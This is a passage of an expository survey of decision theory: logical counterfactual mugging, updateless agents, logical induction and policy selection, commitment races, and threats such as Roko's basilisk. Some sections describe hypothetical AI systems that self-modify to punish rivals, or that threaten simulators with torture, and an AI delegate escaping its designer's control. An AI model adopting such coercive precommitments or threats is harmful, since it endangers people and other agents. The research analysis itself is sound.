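Nesov also considered a version that uses a *logical coin*, a mathematical fact in place of the toss. Suppose the predictor asks the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit is even, he pays her $1,000, but only if she would have paid had it been odd. An agent who has not computed the digit assigns probability one half to each parity, so a policy of paying is again worth $450. If she has computed the digit and found that it is odd, paying seems only to lose her $100.

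A predictor who already knows the digits could deliberately choose an odd one. Soto therefore requires some guarantee that he did not, for example that he asked her for a random number before telling her about the game and used that number to pick the digit.

It is also harder to say what the predictor is predicting. With an ordinary coin, he could run a copy of her program and tell it that the coin landed heads. With a digit, the copy can compute the parity itself. If the digit is even, a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues, there is no fact about what she would have done after verifying that it was odd. The predictor could get around this by replacing the part of her program that computes the parity with the answer "odd" and running the rest. Another commenter suggests comparing proofs. Since "the digit is odd" is false, one can prove both that she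 pays if it is odd and that she refuses if it is odd, so the predictor should go by the shorter proof. But if the digit is easy to compute, both proofs may be very short, and she could lose the $1,000 just because one happened to be shorter.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* also argues for treating the digit like a coin toss. Suppose a program cannot yet compute the digit and has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the mugging, and the program will receive the proceeds. The program's only decision is whether the successor will pay if the predictor asks. In the version discussed there, writing a successor that pays means betting $100 against $10,000 on the digit's parity. If odd and even are equally likely, the bet has an expected value of $4,950. A program that is willing to bet on digits at all will therefore write a successor that pays, even though the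 successor may find the parity as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program would itself refuse in the successor's position, it prefers a successor that decides differently from itself.

The main argument for treating the coin and the digit differently is that the digit could not have had the other parity. The coin may have landed tails in another world, or in another part of this one, where someone like the agent gained from her willingness to pay. This difference matters to someone who believes that both results of a toss occur somewhere. But to someone who believes in a single world where the coin landed heads, the payment for tails is as unreal as the payment for an even digit.

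The agent also has a reason to pay that does not depend on unreal worlds. If people make such offers about many different digits, roughly half the digits will be even, and an agent known to pay will actually collect $1,000 about half the time. Participants in a 2012 discussion of a similar problem disagreed about whether this argument is fair, because it replaces a single bet with a practice of betting. The argument does not apply to an agent who is sure she will never receive another offer.

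### Wei Dai's bargain

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips and wakes up in control of a universe. A trustworthy informant tells the agent that the millionth digit of pi determined who would control the universe and what it could produce.

| Millionth digit | Who has control | What the universe can produce |
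|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip agent | 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | The staple agent | 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples |

In the story the digit is odd, and the paperclip agent confirms this with its own calculation. The staple agent then asks for control. It argues that before either of them knew the digit, they would both have agreed that whoever won control should hand it over. For the paperclip agent, that deal would have offered an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰. Now that it knows the digit, honouring the deal would leave it with no paperclips.

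Dai asks how far this reasoning should go, and why an agent that should honour a deal it would have made without knowing the millionth digit should not also honour one it would have made without knowing that the first digit is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. Rejecting the staple agent's argument is difficult too. If the argument is wrong, perhaps the agent should also refuse the deal before computing the digit, even though the deal then looks ten billion times better than keeping whatever it wins.

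The case is hard enough that Nesov changed his position several times in the discussion. He first argued that the paperclip agent should keep control, because both agents can compute the digit and the loser has nothing to offer. When Dai asked what he would do if he could rewrite himself before doing the calculation, Nesov conceded that he no longer knew the right answer. He then returned to his original view, and later gave it up again.

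A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that an agent would have worked out a fact as simple as 1 = 1 before it could consider any deal, so it would never have committed itself. This suggests that an agent should honour only the deals that some actual earlier state of it would have made. For most agents, that rule excludes deals about 1 + 1 = 2. It is less helpful in Dai's story, where the agent might have had the digit in memory when it woke up. One could then appeal to what its designer knew, but it is not obvious why the agent should care about the designer's ignorance.

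Dai also gives a more practical case, in which two people are building an AI together and must decide how much weight it gives each person's goals. They could fix the weights now, before they know how efficiently the AI can serve each goal, or leave the AI to work out a fair compromise later, when it knows more. If they wait, one of them may find that the facts favour him and no longer want terms he would have accepted earlier.

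### What staying ignorant is worth

Soto concludes that an agent who might face a logical mugging has a reason not to learn the digit of pi involved. If she learns it and lets her choice depend on it, she will refuse to pay when it is odd and so receive nothing when it is even. But she also has ordinary reasons to learn it, since it may be useful elsewhere. Soto thinks the same conflict arises for every piece of information, whether it is a digit of pi or Fermat's Last Theorem.

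Suppose learning the digit would be worth *v* dollars to an agent for other purposes, and she has a 1% chance of receiving the offer. The offer is worth $450 to an agent who will pay, so a 1% chance of it is worth $4.50. Three kinds of agent then have the following expectations.

| Agent | Value of the digit elsewhere | Value of the possible offer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays ignorant and binds herself in time | 0 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
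| Learns the digit and updates | *v* | 0 | *v* |
| Learns the digit but keeps to her earlier policy | *v* | $4.50 | *v* + $4.50 |

If *v* is less than $4.50, the ignorant agent does better than the one who updates. The agent who keeps to her earlier policy does better than both whenever the digit has any other use.

To earn the $4.50, she has to commit to paying after she hears the terms and before she learns the parity. Avoiding the calculation is not enough, because the predictor asks for money only if the digit is odd, so she learns the parity from his request. If she updates on it, she will refuse to pay.

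If she foresees the offer, she can bind herself today, compute the digit tomorrow and expect *v* + $4.50. So ignorance is useful mainly for offers she can't foresee, and only if she can still bind herself when they arrive. Suppose the predictor explains the terms on Monday and reveals the digit on Tuesday. An agent who has not computed the digit by Monday can sign a contract to pay. An agent who has computed it will sign only if it is even, and signing then earns her nothing, because the predictor knows she would not have signed if it had been odd.

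Soto notes that someone who knew exactly how the information would be useful could have both benefits. If she needed the digit only for a television quiz question, she could plan to compute it during the quiz and then forget it. If the only danger were this particular mugging, she could bind herself to pay in that case and use the digit freely in every other. Usually she doesn't know in advance how the digit will be useful or what dangers it will bring, and she may not even know what she could learn.

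A 1% chance of a mugging is far too high, and Soto admits that we will almost certainly never face one. At one chance in a million, the offer is worth less than a twentieth of a cent, and almost any use for the digit would justify computing it. But he worries that bargaining has the same structure, since a negotiator who learns her opponent's position may adapt to it.

### Whether an updateless agent needs to stay ignorant

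In a comment on Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the idea that updateless agents should avoid information. Such an agent reacts to what she learns in the way her past self would have wanted. Even if she knows that the digit is odd, she pays the $100, so she does not lose the bargain by knowing it. She is the third agent in the table. Yudkowsky allows an exception when somebody punishes her just for having learned something, though he thinks that person would have to give up something of value to do so.

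Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and said he had caricatured her when he described her as scared of information. He thinks she still cannot avoid deciding which of her actions should depend on which information. If an action depends on more of what she learns, it will suit the circumstances better, but other people may be able to exploit that dependence, as the human did in the number game. She has to make this decision from her prior, and agents with different priors will make it differently.

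Soto argues that the agent cannot solve this problem by learning everything and only then deciding what to use, because that decision will itself depend on what she has learned. Suppose she knows that the digit is odd and is deciding whether to use this fact when the predictor asks for $100. If she considers everything she knows, she will see that using it saves her $100, and she will use it. If she leaves the digit out of consideration, she is following a policy that she could have chosen before she learned it. Learning first therefore gives her no new way of choosing, although it does no harm if she can keep the digit out of the calculation.

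Yudkowsky is right about the digit of pi. The terms of the offer are simple, a probability of one half is a sensible starting point, and an agent who can keep to her earlier policy gains nothing from ignorance. Soto's objection matters more when the earlier policy was poor. Suppose an agent once decided to ignore any mathematical argument that a negotiating partner shows her, in case he has selected it to manipulate her. If he then shows her a valid proof that the bridge she is designing will collapse, she will build it anyway under that policy, because her earlier self did not know enough to let her use the proof well.

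Neither of them describes an agent who would like to keep to her earlier policy but knows she will not. Most people are probably like this. Such a person may have good reason to leave the digit uncomputed, as a substitute for a commitment she can't make.

Another commenter on Soto's post proposes that an agent should update on the results of its own computations but stay updateless about its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would pay when the mugging depends on a toss but refuse when it depends on a digit. The commenter accepts the loss in the digit case because logical muggings seem rare, and an agent that expected one could make some other commitment, such as building a second agent to handle it.

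Soto first objects, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, that no sharp line separates the two kinds of information. An agent can learn the same digit by reading it from a calculator's display, which is an observation, or by working it out internally, which is a computation. The commenter answers that a designer can draw the line at the agent's input channel. That would make the rule definite but somewhat arbitrary, since whether the agent paid would depend on whether the calculation happened inside or outside it. Soto also points out that other agents may not adopt the rule and could then profit from those that do.

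### Choosing a program instead of an act

An agent that is updateless about mathematics should pay in the logical mugging, but it should calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary prize for naming the digit's parity. It therefore should not always act as if it were ignorant. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) sets out to design an agent that does both. The agent would start with a *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements inherited from creators who could not compute all of them.

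The solution there, which builds on an earlier idea of Dai's, has the agent choose a program to run instead of an act. Suppose the logical prior gives each parity probability one half. For the ordinary prize, "compute the digit and name its parity" wins whether the digit is even or odd, while "say even" wins only if it is even, so the agent computes the digit. In the mugging, "pay if asked" is worth $450 and "compute the digit and refuse if it is odd" is worth nothing, so the agent pays. It can evaluate all these programs without computing the digit.

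For this to work, the prior must cover cases that contradict arithmetic without letting everything follow from the contradiction. The notes describe two failed attempts.

- The first built up a theory one axiom at a time and rejected any axiom that led quickly to a contradiction. This process can get stuck at a point where adding either a statement or its denial produces a quick contradiction.
- The second rated each theory by the proportion of consistency checks it passes, and used the ratings to decide what would be true if a given statement were. On this definition, the axioms of Peano Arithmetic would imply both that they are consistent and that they are not.

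The third attempt used random proofs. It starts with two theories, one in which the digit is even and another in which it is odd. One of them is inconsistent and so proves everything, but when the digit is hard to compute, proofs that exploit the contradiction tend to be long. The agent samples valid proofs from both theories, favoring shorter ones. It looks at those that show what utility would follow if it ran a given program, and uses their frequencies as probabilities. The notes report that with a suitable prior the agent pays in the mugging and computes the digit for the ordinary bet, but they do not explain how to find such a prior in general.

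### Logical induction and policy selection

*Logical Induction* (2016) gave a more systematic account of how mathematical beliefs can improve with computation. It treats a statement's current probability as the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A theorem prover publishes more theorems each day, and the traders are programs that can calculate their trades reasonably fast. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

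Under this condition, if about half the digits in a long series are even and the digits are too hard for the traders to compute, the price of a ticket on "this digit is even" has to approach 50 cents. If the market kept charging 40 cents, a trader could buy every ticket and profit without limit. For similar reasons, the price of any provable statement approaches $1 over time. Because the market has a price for "the trillionth digit is even" before anyone has computed that digit, its earlier prices can serve as a prior.

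Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes that the agent run the market for a short time, use the early prices to choose a policy, then run the market for much longer and apply the policy to the later prices. Suppose the early stage takes a thousand steps, the later stage takes a million, and computing the digit takes ten thousand. The early prices give each parity probability one half, so the agent chooses the policy of paying the mugger. For an ordinary bet on the parity, it chooses the policy of betting on whichever parity the later prices make more likely. The agent knows the digit by the time it acts, but uses it only if the chosen policy calls for it. The same method handles Agent Simulates Predictor, as long as the predictor can work out which policy the early stage selects.

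The method's result depends on how long the early stage runs. If computing the digit took only 500 steps, the agent would already know at that stage that it was odd and would choose to refuse. With a shorter early stage, the agent would accept the bargain again, but its other beliefs would be worse. If the stage were too short to settle whether 1 + 1 is 2 or 3, the agent might agree to pay $100 if it is 2 in return for $1,000 if it is 3. Demski considers this a genuine trade-off, since an agent that accepts muggings on easier facts has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about when to choose the policy.

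In one of his examples, a creator wants an agent that will plant flowers, so he inspects its code and runs it only if he can predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but never having existed would be worse for it. If it already knows that it exists when it chooses a policy, it has nothing to gain from planting. It would therefore have to choose before concluding that it exists, which would be difficult if it started with facts about itself or with sensory data.

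A commenter on Demski's post warns that an AI that updates too little may give up control to entities that we don't think exist, while one that updates too much may miss chances to cooperate. The commenter would prefer a method that respects human intuitions about which facts to be updateless about. Soto later worked with Demski on a framework that included logical learning directly, but he reports that it still left open what the agent should update on. He also doubts that open-minded updatelessness, a proposal that lets an agent revise its earlier judgements in some cases, removes the trade-off.

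### Delegating to a stronger reasoner

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (Garrabrant 2017) explains why a logical coin is so much harder to handle than an ordinary one. In the simple models of updatelessness, the agent is logically omniscient from the start and later only makes observations, so it can write out a complete policy in advance. For counterfactual mugging, the policy has two lines, one for heads and one for tails. The later agent looks up the right line and follows it without having to think.

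An agent that learns mathematics becomes a better reasoner than it was when it chose its policy. At that earlier point, it cannot specify a response to every theorem it may later prove, and it would not understand many of them. It has to choose a program that will include reasoning more powerful than its own. Garrabrant compares this to the problem people have in directing an AI more capable than they are, which he calls robust delegation. The weaker party has control at first because it designs the stronger one, but it may lose control later.

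Garrabrant thinks that an agent can avoid all conflict between its past and future selves only if a single centre of control governs them. The centre has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later, stronger agent has to keep working on the centre's behalf. In policy selection, the early prices are this centre. But policy selection uses those prices to evaluate a program by its expected results, and nothing guarantees that the early stage predicts these correctly.

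Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) expresses this worry about his own proposal. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, so an updateless agent should choose its policy after thinking very little. But logical induction guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs after a short time. The agent would at least have to recognize early on how poor its beliefs were, so that it could choose to wait. Demski still thought updatelessness was worthwhile for ordinary uncertainty, but said that it didn't seem to make sense for logical uncertainty. He was uncomfortable with this conclusion because he doubted that one can cleanly separate the two. He raised the possibility of an agent that learns when to behave updatelessly instead of starting with a fixed prior.

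More recently, researchers have looked for conditions under which an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. Earlier research studied agents that had to prove their later actions would meet some standard. Löb's theorem was an obstacle because it limits a formal system's ability to prove that whatever it proves is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic positive results for agents that maximize expected utility instead, including several kinds of updateless agent.

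### What the predictor holds fixed

*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent needs to care about impossible worlds at all. It describes a powerful logical inductor that knows the relevant digit before the mugging begins. The inductor refuses to pay if the digit would cost it money. If the digit would earn it money, it adopts a policy of paying, which costs nothing because nobody will really ask it to pay. If this convinces the predictor, the inductor gets the reward.

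The trick works only if the inductor behaves the same way in the predictor's imagined case, where the digit has to be different. The inductor can compute the true digit there too and detect the discrepancy. The predictor could falsify that calculation as well, but the inductor's traders compute digits of pi by a huge variety of methods, including encrypted ones and ones that nobody has invented yet. To falsify them all consistently, the predictor would have to falsify more and more of mathematics.

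If the predictor alters only the calculations he can recognize, the result depends on how the agent works internally. Suppose two inductors know the true digit, but he can detect only the second one's calculations of it. In his imagined case, the first still believes the true digit and agrees to pay, while the second believes the false one and refuses, so he rewards only the first. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, because the predictor tampers with the agent's beliefs and then rewards her for what the altered version does.

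It also gives an example in which an agent should look at some of the evidence before choosing her policy. A predictor will pay her $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided that she would have paid him $1 if it had been 0. She can first look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the hidden bit 75% of the time.

- If she ignores the clue and always pays, she expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50.
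- If the clue is 1, a policy of paying is worth ¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, it is worth −$0.25, so she should refuse. Looking first is therefore worth ½ × $1.25 = $0.625.

This assumes that the predictor changes only the hidden bit when he asks what she would have done. If he also changes the clue to match, then whenever the hidden bit is 1, he imagines her seeing a clue of 0 and refusing. He never pays her, but she still pays him when the clue is 1 and the hidden bit is 0, so she loses 12.5 cents on average. In that case she should choose her policy without looking at the clue.

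The general rule is to update on whatever the predictor keeps the same in the case he imagines, and to choose a policy for the rest. *Doubts about Updatelessness* proves this by applying the argument behind Good's theorem to policies instead of acts. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so it does not strictly apply to logical inductors.

The rule partly answers Dai's question about how far to pretend ignorance. How much ignorance the bargain requires depends on how the predictor makes his prediction. If he imagines a different trillionth digit but leaves elementary arithmetic alone, the agent can rely on 1 + 1 = 2 when she chooses her policy. In Dai's own story, however, the staple agent predicts nothing and only appeals to what the two agents would have agreed to. The rule does not apply there, because no predictor's imagined case determines which facts the paperclip agent may use.

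## Commitment races and threats

If an agent can profit only by binding herself before she knows certain facts, she has a reason to hurry. In a *commitment race*, several agents are in this position, and each may try to bind herself before she has learned or thought about what the others will do. Such a race gives an agent another reason not to derive what her information implies, since by working out an opponent's plans she may lose the chance to make him adapt to hers.

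### Why committing first pays in Chicken

In Chicken, each of the two approaching drivers can swerve or go straight. The table gives the first driver's payoff and then the second's.

| First driver | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Goes straight | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver should swerve if she is sure the other will go straight, because she then loses 1 instead of 10, and she should go straight if she is sure he will swerve. When neither can commit, one stable outcome is that each goes straight one time in nineteen and loses about 0.53 on average.

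Now suppose she pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window where he can see it. She can no longer swerve, so he does. She loses nothing and he loses 1. This works only if he sees it while he can still swerve. If he throws out his own wheel at the same moment, each of them loses 10. Each driver therefore wants to throw out the wheel first.

### What "first" means

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) extends this reasoning to any agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their options. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual, because they don't care how they came to face those options. Such an agent will threaten someone who is likely to give in, and will give in to a threat when resisting would be worse for her. If two such agents must divide a pie, the one who commits first to taking most of it can leave the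 other with little.

Reputation often prevents this. A child who hands over his lunch money to a bully invites more demands, so he may be better off refusing. But reputation may not be enough when the stakes are high. Kokotajlo adds that committing first can be an advantage even in repeated games, which can have stable outcomes that heavily favor one player.

"First" here refers to the order in which the agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order in which they act. Suppose Ann chooses on Monday and Ben on Friday. They cannot communicate, but Ann can predict Ben. She works out that he will go straight without thinking about her, so she swerves. Ben has committed first in this sense, although he acts four days later. The human in the number game had the same advantage when he wrote 9 and left the program to adapt.

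Ann could still go straight after predicting what Ben would do, but she no longer had a reason to. If she had committed to going straight before thinking about Ben, and he had predicted this, he might have swerved. An agent who always gives her best response to what she knows can therefore lose the chance to commit just by thinking about her opponent.

An agent can make many commitments at once by becoming updateless. Because she is not logically omniscient, she has to decide how long to study game theory and other agents' programs before she does this. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to stop early is strongest when others can observe her thoughts, because then she can't pretend to have made a commitment.

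### How two agents collide

An agent who expects to meet a rival might reason as follows.

1. If I keep thinking about my rival, I may discover that he has already committed to going straight. I would then swerve and lose 1.
2. If I commit now, and he discovers this before he commits, he will swerve and I will lose nothing.
3. So I should stop thinking about him and commit.

Her argument leaves out the probability, *c*, that he commits before he learns about her. Committing now is worth −10*c* to her. Waiting is worth −1 if it is sure to end in her swerving, so in that case she should commit whenever *c* is below 1/10. Her rival can make the same calculation about her. If each thinks the other's probability of committing this early is below 1/10, both commit and both lose 10.

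Thinking more about the rival would give her a better estimate of *c*, but she is trying to avoid that kind of thinking. She may have to settle for a crude estimate based on how quickly agents in general commit.

Commitment races can lead to conflict even when neither agent is greedy. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

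These two standards can conflict even over a simple division. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to share. Ann can use all of it, but Ben has no use for more than $50. The product of their gains is largest when each gets $50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann about $66.67 and Ben about $33.33, two thirds of the most each could gain. If Ann commits to the second standard and Ben to the first, their demands add up to about $116.67. Each regards the other's demand as bullying and has promised to punish it.

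Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could end up in such a disaster, because the incentive to commit early pushes them to do so before they have thought enough to foresee it and find a better commitment. As a group they would benefit from learning more first, but each can gain by committing before the others.

Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies partly that people are bad at binding themselves. A toddler who threatens to hold her breath until she gets candy cannot carry out the threat, whereas a program may be able to bind itself by rewriting its own code. Others might also find the program's commitment easier to verify and the program harder to retaliate against. Whether these differences make races likely depends on what future AI systems are like, and *The Commitment Races problem* claims only that the stakes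 justify more thought.

### Threats against those who model the threatener

Two agents may influence each other without communicating. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* describes how both may benefit if each predicts what the other wants and does it. A threat can work the same way if the victim predicts the threatener's demand and the threatener predicts whether the victim will obey.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) illustrates this with a story set in 2050. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) A prosperous civilization simulates ways its history could have gone differently. In some of them, an AI that cares only about paperclips has taken over. This AI expects to be simulated and speaks directly to its simulators. It says it will one day simulate them in return and torture them if they have not made enough paperclips. They can shut down the simulation,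 but a similar AI may exist elsewhere. They inspect the simulated AI's code, find that it would carry out the threat, and start making paperclips.

The threat works because its targets examined the AI closely enough to learn its demand and confirm that it was serious. If they had known only that some AI somewhere might threaten somebody, they would not have known what to do, because for every possible AI that wants paperclips, there might be another that wants staples and would punish them for making paperclips. Only detailed knowledge gives them a reason to obey one AI over another, so an agent might refuse to work out the details.

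A victim's refusal to learn of a demand can also remove the threatener's motive for making it. Suppose he gains 10 if she obeys, and loses 1 if she does not and he has to punish her. If she obeys with probability *q*, the expected value of making the threat is 10*q* − (1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 1/11. If she will never learn of the demand, *q* is zero, and a threatener who knows this has nothing to gain.

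By the same calculation, she may not need to refuse to learn about the threat, because *q* is also zero if she knows all about it but will never give in. In the story, before running any simulations, the civilization should have bound itself not to yield. It could then have studied the paperclip AI safely. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* adds a promise to retaliate with half as much harm as the threatener inflicts.

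Yudkowsky, who thinks an updateless agent has no general need to avoid information, suggests a less rigid policy. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets $6. The other considers $5 fair. She can agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he expects slightly less than the $5 he could have had by asking for a fair split. If he demands $9, she can agree with a probability slightly below 5/9. This policy makes unfair demands unprofitable, as always refusing them would, but she still reaches an agreement most of the time when the demand is only a little too high.

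The two approaches assume different things about the threatener. Refusing to think about him protects his target only if he does not tell her his demand and can see that she has not worked it out herself. She must also stop modelling him before she understands him well enough for the threat to affect her, which is difficult if she does not yet know which thoughts would make her vulnerable.

A policy of never giving in does not require ignorance, but it deters only a threatener who wants to profit and who correctly predicts the policy before committing himself. It does not deter someone who enjoys carrying out threats, or someone who has guessed wrong about the target's policy. Anthony DiGiovanni raises the second problem in the discussion of his *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). It may be irrational to threaten someone known to be unyielding, but the threatener may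 have committed himself earlier, when he expected the target to follow some other policy. He may even have avoided learning about the target's policy, for fear that the knowledge would weaken his position.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of a threat against people who think about it is "Roko's basilisk". In 2010 Roko, a user of the LessWrong forum, suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. The prospect of punishment would supposedly give them a reason to help now. People who had never heard the argument would be safe. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it much more famous. He later said he had not thought the argument was correct.

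Decision theorists usually reject it for several reasons. Once the AI exists, punishing people cannot change whether they helped to create it, so the punishment would waste resources. A disposition to punish would benefit the AI only if people today could predict it, and they can't inspect the code of an AI that nobody has built. Anyone who imagines such an AI has made up its demand, and could just as easily imagine one that punishes people who did help. The AI also has no reason to threaten people who would ignore the threat. The civilization in the 2050 story faces a harder problem because it has a working copy of the threatener.

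### Discovering a possibility after committing

An agent who never gives in may do badly if some opponents will not give in either, and she may not have thought of such opponents when she chose her policy. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what she should do when she later thinks of them. Thinking of a possibility for the first time is called *awareness growth*, and it differs from learning whether a familiar possibility is true.

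In Macé and colleagues' version of Chicken, a predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making her own. A normal predictor foresees her policy and chooses his best response to it. He swerves if she would go straight, or "dare", whatever he did, and he dares if she would swerve in response. Another type of predictor dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type "crazy", but it could also be someone with an unusual idea of fairness, or someone who has mispredicted her. Let *p* be Alice's prior probability that she faces a predictor who always dares.

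| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against one who always dares | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The policies are equally good when *p* is 10%. Above that, Alice should swerve if he dares. Always daring is the better policy at 5%, where she loses 0.5 on average, but at 50% she loses 5 on average.

Suppose Alice has never thought of a predictor who always dares. She expects every predictor to swerve if she is committed to daring, so she makes that commitment. She then sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that he might always dare. She cannot use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable this is, because she had divided all of her probability among the possibilities she knew about.

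A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and sticks to her policy, so she crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had been aware of everything she is aware of now, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If she thinks she should have given the two types equal probability, she swerves.

This is still a form of updatelessness. Alice uses the predictor's move as a source of new ideas, but not as evidence about which type he is. Suppose she decides that the right prior probability that he always dares would have been 5%. She then dares too, although she can see that he has dared and that she will lose 10 instead of 1. She accepts this because, by her revised prior, always daring loses her only 0.5 on average.

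### How others can exploit an open mind

A normal predictor can take advantage of an open-minded Alice. If he knows that his daring will make her think of predictors who always dare and put their probability above 1/10, he should dare. She will then swerve and lose 1. The same predictor would have foreseen that a closed-minded agent would dare anyway, so he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing.

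Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent cannot both follow the best policy by her revised prior and rule out this kind of exploitation. She could refuse to revise her policy whenever revising it would let someone exploit her. In this game, she would then always dare, and by a revised prior of one half she would lose 5 on average instead of 1. Macé and colleagues think this approach puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice had been aware of both types from the start, she would have chosen to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too.

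How well Alice does by being open-minded depends on her revised prior. Suppose she meets 100 predictors who all know how she thinks, and that on becoming aware of both types, she gives equal probability to normal predictors and those who always dare. The normal ones then all dare too, so she loses 1 each time, or 100 in total. A closed-minded agent would lose 50 if 5 of the 100 predictors would always dare, and 200 if 20 would. Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose the prior. One popular proposal is that she keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities she already knew about, but this does not determine the probability of the new one.

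Kokotajlo objected that the race starts again, this time over what agents make each other aware of. An agent who knows that others are open-minded can commit to an outlandish strategy they have never considered. When they discover it, they will revise their priors to include it, and may conclude that they should have planned to give in. Everyone then has a reason to make outlandish commitments early. He allowed that someone's revised prior may be harder to change than her ordinary beliefs, because a move she has already thought of would not change her prior.

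In reply, defenders of the proposal said that others can influence an open-minded agent only by making her aware of things that she would have wanted to consider from the start. Kokotajlo did not see why this made such influence less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, since someone who gives in to threats may also approve of giving in, given that people threaten her. The reply is also too optimistic, because the person who supplies the ideas can choose which possibilities to show her. If he shows her that some people never back down, without showing her that many others only pretend to be like that, she may give in more often than she would if she were aware of both.

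The defenders' answer is stronger as a reason to keep thinking. An agent in a race may be afraid to consider new possibilities because they could weaken her commitments. An open-minded agent already intends to judge those commitments by a better-informed prior, so if she discovers a possibility that changes her policy, she regards the change as a correction. But she may want to become closed-minded if that would make others treat her differently. Macé and colleagues note that a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate, and so more effective as a commitment.

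Open-mindedness also doesn't settle what to do about mathematics. Kokotajlo pointed out that agents build up their hypotheses by reasoning as well as by observation, and that they could race to influence each other's reasoning too. To apply the proposal to reasoning, Alice would have to say what probability she should have given a theorem before she proved it. The defenders accepted that nobody knows how to do this, but said it was a problem for every theory that uses logical priors.

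### Whether an agent can design the race away

Soto is pessimistic about finding a general solution. As with the digit of pi, an agent has to decide from some prior how much her actions should depend on what she learns. In a world with many other agents, Soto expects any such prior to leave out far too much for the agent to commit herself forever with confidence.

A participant in the discussion of his argument proposed designing agents so that no information can harm them. In Chicken, two such agents would first try to agree on a fair lottery over who swerves, in which each loses 0.5 on average. If one finds that her opponent has instead committed to going straight, she goes straight too with some small probability. With the payoffs in the first table, any probability above 5% leaves him worse off on average than the lottery would. At 6%, he loses 0.6 on average and she loses 1.54. She would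 lose only 1 if she always swerved, but her policy gives others a reason to accept the lottery.

Soto replied that this works only if the opponent responds to the incentive. The opponent might have an equally firm policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from his own. Also, once the agent has learned that he will go straight, a further risk of crashing only makes her situation worse, so she needs some reason to keep to the policy. Soto thinks that an agent can make all information harmless to herself only by being completely updateless, and that this would be a bad way to make decisions. He accepts that many agents might start with priors that make it safe to think about cooperation, and so could avoid a race.

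Yudkowsky expects races only among agents who respond foolishly to commitments, but he admits that he has no way to derive the right response from first principles. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Kokotajlo's view is between theirs. He considers the risk unacceptably high but expects advanced AI systems will probably settle most disputes at least as well as people do. An agent who expects to meet many others that resist exploitation has less to gain from an aggressive commitment, which may only start a series of fights.

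### The argument that there is no hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that agents in a race are under little time pressure. An agent can take as long as she likes to choose her commitment, as long as she does so before simulating the other party. Two superintelligent systems could both put off simulating each other, think carefully about what a reasonable stranger would accept, and make compatible commitments.

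If two sides make commitments that overlap slightly, a graduated punishment could keep the damage small. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each will destroy whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment increases the other, but the shares converge to 47% each, so an overlap of 2 points destroys 6% of the pie.

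Without the additional punishment, someone could demand 70% in the hope of meeting a partner who asks for only 30%. If the partner turned out to want 51%, the greedy side would still keep 49%, so it would have lost nothing by trying.

Larger disagreements destroy much more under the same kind of rule. If each side demands 55%, each ends up with 35%. If each demands 60%, each ends up with 20%, destroying 60% of the pie. The proposal therefore depends on the two sides guessing each other's demands quite accurately without simulating each other. They might do so when an equal split is the obvious choice, but Ann and Ben had two respectable standards for dividing their $100.

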